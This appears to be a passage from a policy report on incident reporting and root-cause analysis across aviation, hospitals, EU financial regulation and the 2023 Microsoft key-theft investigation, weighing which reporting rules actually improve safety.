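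Accidents and serious incidents also get a separate investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets aviation standards. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's central rule, that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and that "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

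Investigators are kept separate for two reasons. First, witnesses are more likely to be candid with someone who is not preparing a case against them, and Annex 13 restricts the use of sensitive records, such as cockpit recordings and witness statements, for other purposes. Second, the regulator may have contributed to the accident, for example by approving a bad design. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, includes the requirement that the investigating authority be independent of the aviation authorities. The country where the accident happened usually leads, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final report within 12 months, or else an interim statement on each anniversary.

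Governments do not always respect this independence. ICAO decided to strengthen Annex 13 after authorities ended or transferred some investigations into accidents with suspected links to unlawful interference.

Investigators can recommend changes but cannot order them. A country that receives a recommendation under Annex 13 has 90 days to state what action it is taking or why it will take none. American law gives the Department of Transportation the same deadline for recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US investigator. The board publishes each recommendation's status, including whether it considers the response acceptable. The FAA can still refuse a recommendation, but it must do so publicly and give reasons.

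### What each airline gives, and what it sees

An airline's own flight recordings can show how often its aircraft come in too fast or too steeply, which NASA's reports cannot. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to pool such data. Seven airlines joined at first, and more than 220 operators have now signed up, according to ASIAS's published history.

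According to ASIAS, each airline contributes safety reports from its crews and mechanics, along with digital flight data such as speed, altitude and flap position. Both go to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and has no commercial interest in the results. In the early years, analysts ran queries across separate airline and government servers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Since 2015 the participants have allowed MITRE to combine their data flight by flight. An analyst can now match a pilot's account of a rough approach with the recorded rate of descent, the radar track and the weather.

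MITRE removes identifying details, and analysts look for patterns that a single airline might miss. Teams from government and industry then decide which problems to study and what to recommend. Each airline still owns its data and cannot directly access any other airline's. It receives the study findings, industry-wide trends and a benchmark, which ASIAS calls an "aggregate de-identified norm". If 3% of an airline's approaches are unstable and the norm is 1.5%, the airline learns that its rate is twice the norm, but not which rivals have lower rates.

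The FAA may use the pooled data only to identify, monitor and reduce risks across the whole system, never to punish. A separate FAA regulation bars the agency from using an airline's recorded flight data in enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The FAA used ASIAS data to warn airlines in 2014 about the risk of taking off without the flaps set, and in 2018 that crews at San Francisco might calculate take-off performance for the wrong runway. In Denver, a decade of work on possible collisions between aircraft landing on parallel runways led to a new offset approach in 2022. The Washington Times (2013) reported that, by the FAA's own count, the system had helped officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives.

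Confidentiality makes it hard for the regulator to find the worst airline. In the same article the FAA conceded that confidentiality agreements partly limited what it could do, but argued that airlines would not hand over the data without them. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA inspectors lacked access to national trend information that could have improved their oversight, HSToday reported. ASIAS largely leaves it to the airline with the 3% figure to act, whereas INPO puts pressure on the management of a badly run nuclear plant. The ASIAS approach is probably what competitors will accept, but it offers little protection against an airline that ignores its own benchmark.

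### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

The previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS used. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew had not recorded the continuous stall warning or switching off the motor in the log, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the two most useful facts.

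The first warnings to other airlines came quickly. Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA an emergency directive the next day, both pointing pilots to an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. Neither document named MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published by its Democratic majority in September 2020, describes how the FAA removed the name from its draft. The agency explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

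This was a reasonable concern for a checklist but a poor reason not to tell pilots about the system beforehand. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive did not give pilots an adequate understanding of MCAS, and that the symptoms differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

Boeing had also failed to disclose an earlier defect. In August 2017 it discovered that a standard alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked on fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft. The company decided this was not a safety problem, postponed the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash.

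In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

Some arithmetic may help to explain why. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for a year). At that rate, 387 aircraft would have had roughly a 3% chance of a crash in the eight months before the expected fix. But at the time of the Lion Air crash, the fleet had only about 240 aircraft and had been in service for 17 months, so it had accumulated at most 340 aircraft-years. One crash is weak evidence about the true rate, but a crash after so few aircraft-years should have made the FAA suspect that its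 estimate was far too low.

The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or its customers.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. In February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air accident to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed, but could not turn the wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

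Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The NTSB also complained that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But even if a better crew could have saved the aircraft, the FAA had assumed in its estimate that nearly every crew would.

FAA administrator Stephen Dickson told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA had already decided in November that MCAS needed a design change. The agency knew enough to order a fix, so its uncertainty about the root cause cannot justify its choice.

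Annex 13 did not help here, because the final Lion Air report appeared in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. Until then, the decision to keep the MAX flying lay with the FAA, which had certified the aircraft and relied heavily on Boeing for information. Regulators in other countries began grounding the MAX within a day or so of the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. An independent final report does little for people who fly before it is published, so someone independent should also review the decision on whether to keep flying in the meantime.

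### What report counts can measure

A higher number of reports may mean that there is more danger or that people are more willing to report. One near miss can also produce separate reports from two pilots and a controller. The European Union states in the regulation's preamble that nobody should use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance. This is sensible where the data consist of reports, because an airline ranked on them could improve its score by reporting less.

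Accident figures are harder to manipulate, but they do not isolate the effect of reporting. The industry's joint safety team reported an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation in the decade to 2007, but ASIAS began only at the end of that period. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, which leaves too few fatal accidents to show which later measure made the difference.

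Flight recordings and radar tracks are better for this purpose because they also cover uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate a rate. But the data help only if someone analyzes them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found thousands of earlier dangerously close encounters there, according to Firehouse's *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*. The NTSB counted 15,214 cases from October 2021 to December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

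The NTSB's final report concluded that the FAA's air traffic arm had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk", as quoted by FedScoop. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), listed the lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues. She also described how the danger had become routine. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and one manager described a habit of "just make it work". Radar warnings of possible conflicts were so common that one was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. People who see near misses every week may stop thinking of them as something to report.

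After a near miss in 2013 at the site of the later collision, a working group advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, and the agency did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA closed that stretch of the route only after the collision. The Department of Transportation must formally answer recommendations from the NTSB within 90 days, but the working group had no such right to a reply.

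## Hospitals: what required root-cause analyses have achieved

Hospitals offer the best available test of whether requiring organizations to find root causes makes anyone safer. Neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules require every report to state a cause. Hospitals borrowed root-cause analysis from these industries in the 1990s, and accreditors and governments then required hospitals to do one after each of their most serious failures. Hospitals are also easier to study than reactors or airliners, because there are thousands of them and they repeat the same mistakes, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient, often enough for researchers to count.

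### What a hospital must do after a serious event

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit body, accredits most American hospitals. Accreditation lets them show that they meet the conditions for treating patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) covers events that reach a patient and cause death, permanent harm or severe harm. It also covers surgery on the wrong patient, regardless of how much harm results.

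After a sentinel event, the hospital has 45 business days to complete a systematic analysis, usually a root-cause analysis, and a plan of corrective actions. It must then carry out the plan and monitor whether it works. But it does not have to report the event to the Joint Commission. If it does report it, the Commission's specialists review the analysis. Accreditation inspectors are told not to search for sentinel events, and they do not judge whether an analysis is credible, although they can object if there isn't one. A hospital that does not report an event can therefore meet the deadline with a poor analysis that no outsider reads.

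State laws fill part of this gap. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain kinds of harm, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a memo from the inspector general's office at the US health department. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes New York's system, which requires a root-cause analysis for the most serious category. The hospital in the study finished its analyses within 30 to 60 days and uploaded them to a state database, where officials could compare them with those of other hospitals.

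The 2015 version of England's Serious Incident Framework gave hospitals two working days to report a serious incident and 60 working days to finish a root-cause analysis. The local body that paid for the care then reviewed the analysis before closing the case.

### Weak and strong corrective actions

Researchers usually judge these analyses by the strength of the actions they lead to, using a scale that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed. Suppose a nurse connects a feeding tube to a line into a patient's vein. Training nurses to check each line is a weak action, because it depends on a busy person remembering. A bedside checklist is a medium one. Buying feeding tubes with a connector that does not fit a vein line is a strong one, because nobody can then make the mistake.

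Weak actions, such as training and new policies, fail because many hospital errors are slips, which people make while doing a familiar task without thinking about it. Someone who already knows the rule gains little from hearing it again. The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) accepts these actions as temporary or supporting measures, but calls for at least one medium or strong action for every root cause. It also calls for measuring whether staff carried out each action or whether the action worked.

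The scale is based mostly on engineering principles and expert judgment. A strong rating is a reasonable prediction that an action will prevent harm, but confirming the prediction requires measuring the harm that occurs.

### What the analyses recommend

Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 root-cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York carried out between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, nearly two-thirds, the team decided that the care met the standard and proposed no solutions. In the other 106, the most common proposals were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). These shares may be slightly inaccurate, because the paper's abstract gives a total of 731 proposals and its main text gives 499.

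One surgical team left a sponge in a patient. Investigators concluded that the hospital's "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising it at two meetings. In another case, two patients had the same surname and staff gave a lung scan to the wrong one. The hospital responded by reminding staff how to identify patients.

Surgeons kept leaving objects in patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repetition to the poor quality of the solutions. That is plausible, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and the study had no comparison group, so there might have been even more cases without the analyses.

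Later studies found a similar preference for weak actions elsewhere. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, and found no strong recommendation in 72% of the analyses. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, found even weaker recommendations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, where 61% were for training and education. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024), a study of one American teaching hospital, also tracked whether staff completed their planned actions.

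| Study | What the researchers graded | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | Recommendations from 227 analyses, Victoria, 2010–2015 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Recommendations from 214 analyses, Hong Kong, over two years | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* | 148 actions after 67 events, one US hospital, 2020–2021 (9% lacked enough detail to grade) | 57% | 24% | 10% |

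The American hospital completed 82 of its 84 weak actions but only 11 of its 15 strong ones, so about 7% of everything it planned was both strong and finished. Weak actions are easier to complete. A manager can deliver a reminder at the next staff meeting, while new equipment needs money, and a safer connector needs a manufacturer willing to make it. An authority that checks only the overall completion rate will therefore tend to give higher ratings to hospitals that plan weaker actions.

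### Suicides on veterans' wards

The best evidence that strong actions prevent repeat events comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals. Its patient safety centre requires a root-cause analysis after every inpatient suicide. A network-wide review of these analyses suggested that physical features of the wards had contributed to the deaths. The department turned the findings into a checklist of hazards. From November 2007, every hospital with a ward for actively suicidal patients had to use the checklist to inspect that ward every three months and report what it had found and fixed.

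Mills and Watts reported in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards and had dealt with 5,834 of them by the end of the first year. In *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (2016), Watts, Shiner and colleagues reported that the suicide rate fell from 4.2 per 100,000 admissions before the checklist to 0.74 afterwards, with 24 deaths in the earlier period and five in the later one.

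Comparing the two averages exaggerates the checklist's effect, because the suicide rate had already dropped from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, before the checklist became compulsory. But the earlier decline probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. At the 2007 rate, the lowest of any year before the checklist, the wards would have had about nine suicides between 2011 and 2015, but they had one.

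The study had no comparison hospitals, and it counted deaths from the hospitals' own analyses, which may have missed some. Watts and colleagues also acknowledge that the wards may have admitted less severely ill patients over time, or that some patients may have died after discharge rather than on the ward. Even so, the study is much better evidence than a count of recommendations.

Besides root-cause analysis, the improvement depended on a central office that read every hospital's reports, could order every ward to change, and asked every three months whether it had. Before the checklist, the network had about three such deaths a year across more than a hundred hospitals, so an average hospital would have seen one only every few decades. No hospital could have found the pattern in its own reports. The department's national offices send surgical staff redacted summaries of surgical errors,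 according to *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*.

### Harm that hospitals never record

A hospital can only analyse an event that it knows about, and HHS OIG has twice measured how often hospitals know. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from the records of a random sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, rather than from hospitals' reports. Coders looked for diagnoses that patients did not have on arrival, nurses checked the records for signs of harm, and reviewers picked out patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 cases that this search had produced and identified 302 harm events. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event.

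HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeated the exercise with patients discharged ten years later.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Events captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
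| Events missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

Hospitals probably did improve, but the two reports measure slightly different things. In the later sample, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, which depend mainly on staff deciding to file a report, so comparing the two figures cannot show how much more willing staff have become to report.

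Why staff did not report these events matters to anyone who has to write a trigger. In the 2012 study, staff reported every fall, which hospitals train them to do, but only one of 17 events involving catheters and two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Administrators thought staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. None of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed had a list of events that staff had to report. In the 2025 study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

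Hospitals do not investigate most of the events they capture either. Of the 48 captured events in the later sample for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Many of the others were probably too minor for a compulsory analysis, so this does not show that hospitals broke the rules. Compulsory reporting is more worrying. State rules required hospitals to report eight of the captured events, but they reported one. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital could not confirm whether it had told the state. Eight events are too few for a precise rate, but HHS OIG had found similarly low reporting earlier.

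Clearer definitions of reportable events should help. From January 2027 the Joint Commission will include the National Quality Forum's list of serious reportable events in its own (Joint Commission and NQF, 2026). More than 30 states already use the NQF list in some form, according to 24x7 Magazine. There has been less progress on enforcement. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's inspectors give priority to the rule that requires hospitals to track harm and analyse its causes, but in November 2025 it closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

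The share of Medicare patients harmed during hospital stays barely changed over a decade, from an estimated 27% in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) and its predecessor. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. But hospitals never analysed most of these events, so the figures are a poor test of what analyses achieve when hospitals do them.

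### Why England changed its framework

England's old rules required a root-cause analysis for every incident above the threshold. Hospitals repeatedly investigated similar falls and pressure ulcers, each time under the 60-day deadline. MPs and the hospital inspectorate criticised the quality of the results. In August 2022 NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and expected hospitals to move to it by autumn 2023.

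The new framework drops the "serious incident" category. Each organisation examines its record of incidents and writes a plan stating which kinds it will investigate in depth. Some events, including deaths probably caused by problems in care, still require a full investigation. For others, staff may hold a short review with the team involved or study a group of similar events. Hibbert and colleagues had recommended something similar in Victoria, where they thought the time spent on repeated investigations might be better spent looking for themes across existing reports. The veterans' checklist came from a similar search for themes across reports.

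A hospital that chooses its own priorities can leave out the failures it would least like to examine, and outsiders no longer have a fixed rule to check it against. Early evaluations have mostly studied how hospitals adopted the framework, which cannot show whether patients are safer. The number of investigations cannot show this either, because the framework is designed to reduce it.

### Whether the method or its execution is at fault

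Defenders of root-cause analysis argue that hospitals do it badly. In 2015 a National Patient Safety Foundation panel tried to improve the method and renamed it Root Cause Analysis and Action, or RCA2, according to PSQH's *Report from NPSF Revitalizes Root Cause Analysis*. According to AHRQ PSNet, the US health research agency's patient safety site, RCA2 relies on smaller teams that are independent of the event and puts more emphasis on lasting solutions.

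A good deal of evidence supports this view. At the New York hospital, the typical team had six to eight members, included leaders from the departments involved, and met once or twice. Kwok and colleagues blamed the weak recommendations in Hong Kong partly on a lack of training and expertise, and on the complexity of making large changes. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes how a hospital tried in 2010 to copy Britain's rule that clinical teams analyse the root cause of every bloodstream infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The attempt failed at first because frontline staff did not regard the analyses as their job, and the work got done only when infection specialists took it over. Britain's campaign against MRSA succeeded, but it combined the analyses with several other measures, so nobody can say how much the analyses contributed.

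Training can also improve the recommendations investigators write. *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* reports better recommendations after a training session, but the participants were at a patient safety conference, not investigating an incident at their own hospital. Wolf, Gorman and colleagues describe a more realistic attempt in *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*. A group of seven hospitals in Virginia brought in specialists in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures) to design stronger actions.

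Almost nobody has properly measured whether incidents recur. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. In one study it covers, local managers rated 84% of the completed actions as having made things better or much better, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals, so their ratings are weak evidence that patients were safer.

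The existing studies show that hospitals can meet a requirement to produce root-cause analyses while mostly proposing training and reminders, as happened in three countries with different rules. The studies don't settle whether the method or its execution is at fault, but that matters little to a lawmaker, because a law that works only with skilled investigators must also provide for them. Nor can the studies show whether a well-conducted analysis prevents more harm than the same money spent on, say, extra nurses. A trial could test part of this by giving some hospitals independent, trained teams a year or two before others and comparing how often the same events recurred. The researchers would have to count those events from patients' records, because better investigators might also prompt staff to report more.

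## Banks and cloud services: staged reports that end with a cause

Hospitals can spend weeks on a root-cause analysis because a sponge left in one patient does not immediately endanger patients elsewhere. But a computer failure at one bank can affect others within minutes, since banks constantly pay one another and rent software from the same suppliers. European Union law therefore makes banks report in stages. They must send a first notice within about a day, an update roughly three days later, and a final report stating the root cause about a month after that.

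The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. Since 17 January 2025, it has required some 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and crypto-asset services, to report major computer incidents.

### The deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a bank to send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, it has four hours from that decision. The notification must cover what happened, how staff discovered it, which countries it affects and, if the bank has the information, where it originated.

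The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, even if nothing has changed, and the bank must update it once normal service returns. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report. It must give the root causes, the date the bank dealt with them, and the costs.

Unlike the American nuclear rule, this requirement has no exception for unknown causes. But the one-month deadline runs from the latest update, so a bank still investigating can apparently extend it by filing another update. A bank that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority beforehand and explain why.

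The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, sets a similar timetable for cloud providers, power companies, hospitals and many other organisations. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. The final report must give either the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident, so a company can comply by writing "ransomware" without explaining how the attackers got in. The EU has since adopted staged reports for AI models too.

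### One payment outage, from failure to final report

The trigger is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of financial counterparties; more than 10% of the normal daily number or value of transactions |
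| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different customers; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; a likely loss of customers that materially affects the business |
| Duration | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than two |
| Geography | Two or more EU countries feel the effects |
| Data | Damage to, or loss or exposure of, data that harms the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
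| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A malicious break-in to critical systems that may lead to data losses is major on its own.

Suppose a bank's card payments start to fail at 09:00 on Tuesday 6 October, and staff notice ten minutes later. The fault affects 150,000 of the bank's two million card customers, which is only 7.5% but exceeds the absolute limit of 100,000. Just after 11:00 the outage passes two hours, which meets a second threshold, and at 11:30 the bank classifies the incident as major. It has until 15:30 to notify the authority. Engineers restore payments at 14:00, and the bank sends its notice at 15:00. The intermediate report is due by 15:00 on Friday. If the bank sends it that day, the final report is due by 9 November.

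If the engineers had finished by 10:30, the bank might not have had to report anything, unless journalists had noticed or the costs had passed €100,000. DORA thus leaves out most near misses. Firms may voluntarily notify the authority of a serious cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident. Repeated failures are a useful exception. If smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause occur at least twice within six months and together meet the thresholds, the bank must report them as one major incident. It must check for such patterns every month.

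The bank's investigators find that a security certificate, a digital credential that the payment system needs to make connections, expired. The supplier that runs the system sent its reminders to an employee who had left the bank, and nobody had taken over the job.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains the form on which a bank states the cause. The bank chooses one or more of five broad causes, each with narrower options: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. The expired certificate could reasonably count as "unclear roles and responsibilities" (a process failure), an omission (human error) or a third-party failure (an external event). The bank may select all three, but another bank with the same fault might select only third-party failure.

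The written explanation should be more informative, because the bank must describe the sequence of events and the underlying causes, show how each remedy addresses those causes, and set out the lessons from its own review. An engineer at another bank could read this and check who receives the certificate reminders at their own bank.

### What the other banks learn

Other banks do not get to read a bank's report. Under DORA's Article 22, as reproduced on the legal information site Better Regulation, the authority must acknowledge each report and "may, where feasible" send the bank feedback, such as anonymised information on similar threats. NIS2 is somewhat stronger, since the authority should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible and give advice if the company asks. Regulators share much more with one another. When they pass on a DORA report, they must include all of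 its contents without anonymising them.

The EU's three financial supervisory bodies, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, give the whole industry a yearly anonymised summary of major incidents. The first, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (June 2026), covers 3,383 incidents. Banks reported more than 60% of them, and about a third of the total affected more than one country.

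Firms attributed half of the incidents to system failures, 32% to external events, 19% to process failures and 12% to human error, and could choose more than one cause. Of all the incidents, 29% stemmed from failures at suppliers and other third parties. That figure can help a supervisor decide which suppliers to examine. A bank could use it to argue for a larger budget for checking its suppliers, but hardly to prevent a particular failure. After the card outage described above, other banks would learn only that there had been one more process failure. The summary omits the narrower categories of cause, although every final report includes them.

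The section on corrective actions is equally general, mentioning better monitoring, testing and change management, which any bank's technology department would already know to consider. Two events get a fuller description, but both were already public. In February 2025 the system that settles large euro payments between banks was down for about ten hours after a storage component failed in a way that nobody had seen before in similar systems. Few banks could learn much from such a rare fault. The other event was a power cut that hit Spain and Portugal in April.

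The data also have serious gaps. The count omits about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. Almost 40% of the reports gave the cost as zero, which the European Supervisory Authorities suspect is often wrong, since staff time counts as a cost. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised firms to prioritize their reporting processes, which is sound advice but does not prevent outages.

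The supervisors also suggest that the low share of cybersecurity incidents, 10%, shows that existing safeguards work, but it could mean that firms missed some intrusions.

Automated checks are due to start in 2026, and the better data will help. But the supervisors could make the next summary much more useful simply by publishing the narrower causes and a few dozen anonymised explanations. Some explanations would have to stay secret because they would help attackers or identify the bank, but an explanation involving an expired certificate is unlikely to do either.

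### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

None of this tests whether a stated cause is true. A 2023 break-in at Microsoft is a better test, because outsiders later examined it in detail.

In May and June of that year, hackers linked to China read email in 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. About 60,000 emails were downloaded from the State Department alone. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

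When someone logs in, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a digital pass that other servers accept if it carries a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had to explain how the hackers got the key and why a consumer key gave access to government mailboxes.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September, explained the mailbox breach. The email system's developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked whether a key was for consumers or organisations, and had added no check of their own. This is a good root-cause statement because other developers who used the library could look for the same mistake.

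The explanation of the theft was just as detailed. In April 2021 a signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory. A timing fault left the key in the snapshot, which staff then moved to a less protected network for debugging. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that network. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable mechanism. It said it had finished its technical investigation and corrected the faults. iTnews' *Crash log exposed Microsoft Outlook keys to threat actor* then called the sequence "the root cause".

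Microsoft had never found a snapshot containing the key. The public learned this only from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that the Biden administration set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft realised soon after publishing its account that it was inaccurate, and told the board so in November 2023. It called the errors "not material" and left the post unchanged. The company had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer, but in March 2024 it still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

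On 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, Microsoft placed a correction above the original post. Microsoft now said it had found no snapshot containing the key. It also said the timing fault had affected whether a snapshot could leave the secure system, not whether the key was in it, and that the rules had not prohibited moving snapshots out, though this was not standard practice. Microsoft still thought some operational error had let the key out, but it no longer had evidence for the specific explanation it had first published.

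For six months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. The board rightly considered this serious, because a company that does not know how it lost a key cannot know whether another could be lost the same way. The list of completed repairs probably made the false reassurance more convincing.

A law with a deadline for stating the cause would not have solved this problem. Microsoft published its explanation about ten weeks after discovering the forged tokens, and DORA would normally have required a cause sooner. DORA's form offers five broad causes but no "unknown" option, and it has no field for how confident the company is. A better rule would let companies report an unknown cause, require them to separate evidence from conjecture, and require a prompt correction when a stated cause turns out to be wrong.

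### What the outside investigators added

The board never found out how the hackers stole the key either, but it did find a root cause. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The 2016 key was due for retirement in March 2021, and if Microsoft had retired it, the hackers could not have used it in 2023, however they obtained it. Microsoft's September post mentioned none of this.

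The Cyber Safety Review Board could also compare Microsoft with its competitors. Google had rebuilt its login system to rely as far as possible on tokens recorded in a database, so that it could detect tokens it had not issued. Amazon signs each request so that the signature authorises only one action. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it had never issued. A company investigating itself would struggle to make this comparison, because it cannot interview its rivals' security engineers.

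Victims also supplied evidence, but the Commerce Department had not bought the extra logging, so it could not see what the hackers had done before Microsoft switched it on. The board recommended that cloud providers give customers such logs free and keep them for at least six months by default. It also wanted providers to log all access to their signing keys and keep those records for at least two years after a key expires. These recommendations address the lack of logs that has left the theft unexplained.

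The board concluded from this that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, which few companies would write about themselves.

The board interviewed 20 organisations. Microsoft gave it extensive briefings and written answers, and the board praised the company's full cooperation. But much of the board's account of Microsoft's internal investigation rests on what the company told it. When the board asked about plans to correct the September post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice.

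### A board that depended on goodwill

The board had no subpoena power, so it could not compel anyone to answer. The Department of Homeland Security proposed giving it that power in 2023, but Congress did not act. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the federal government was both a victim and a large customer. A company with less to lose might have refused, and the board would then probably never have learned that the snapshot was missing. The board could not order changes either, since it was an advisory body, according to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

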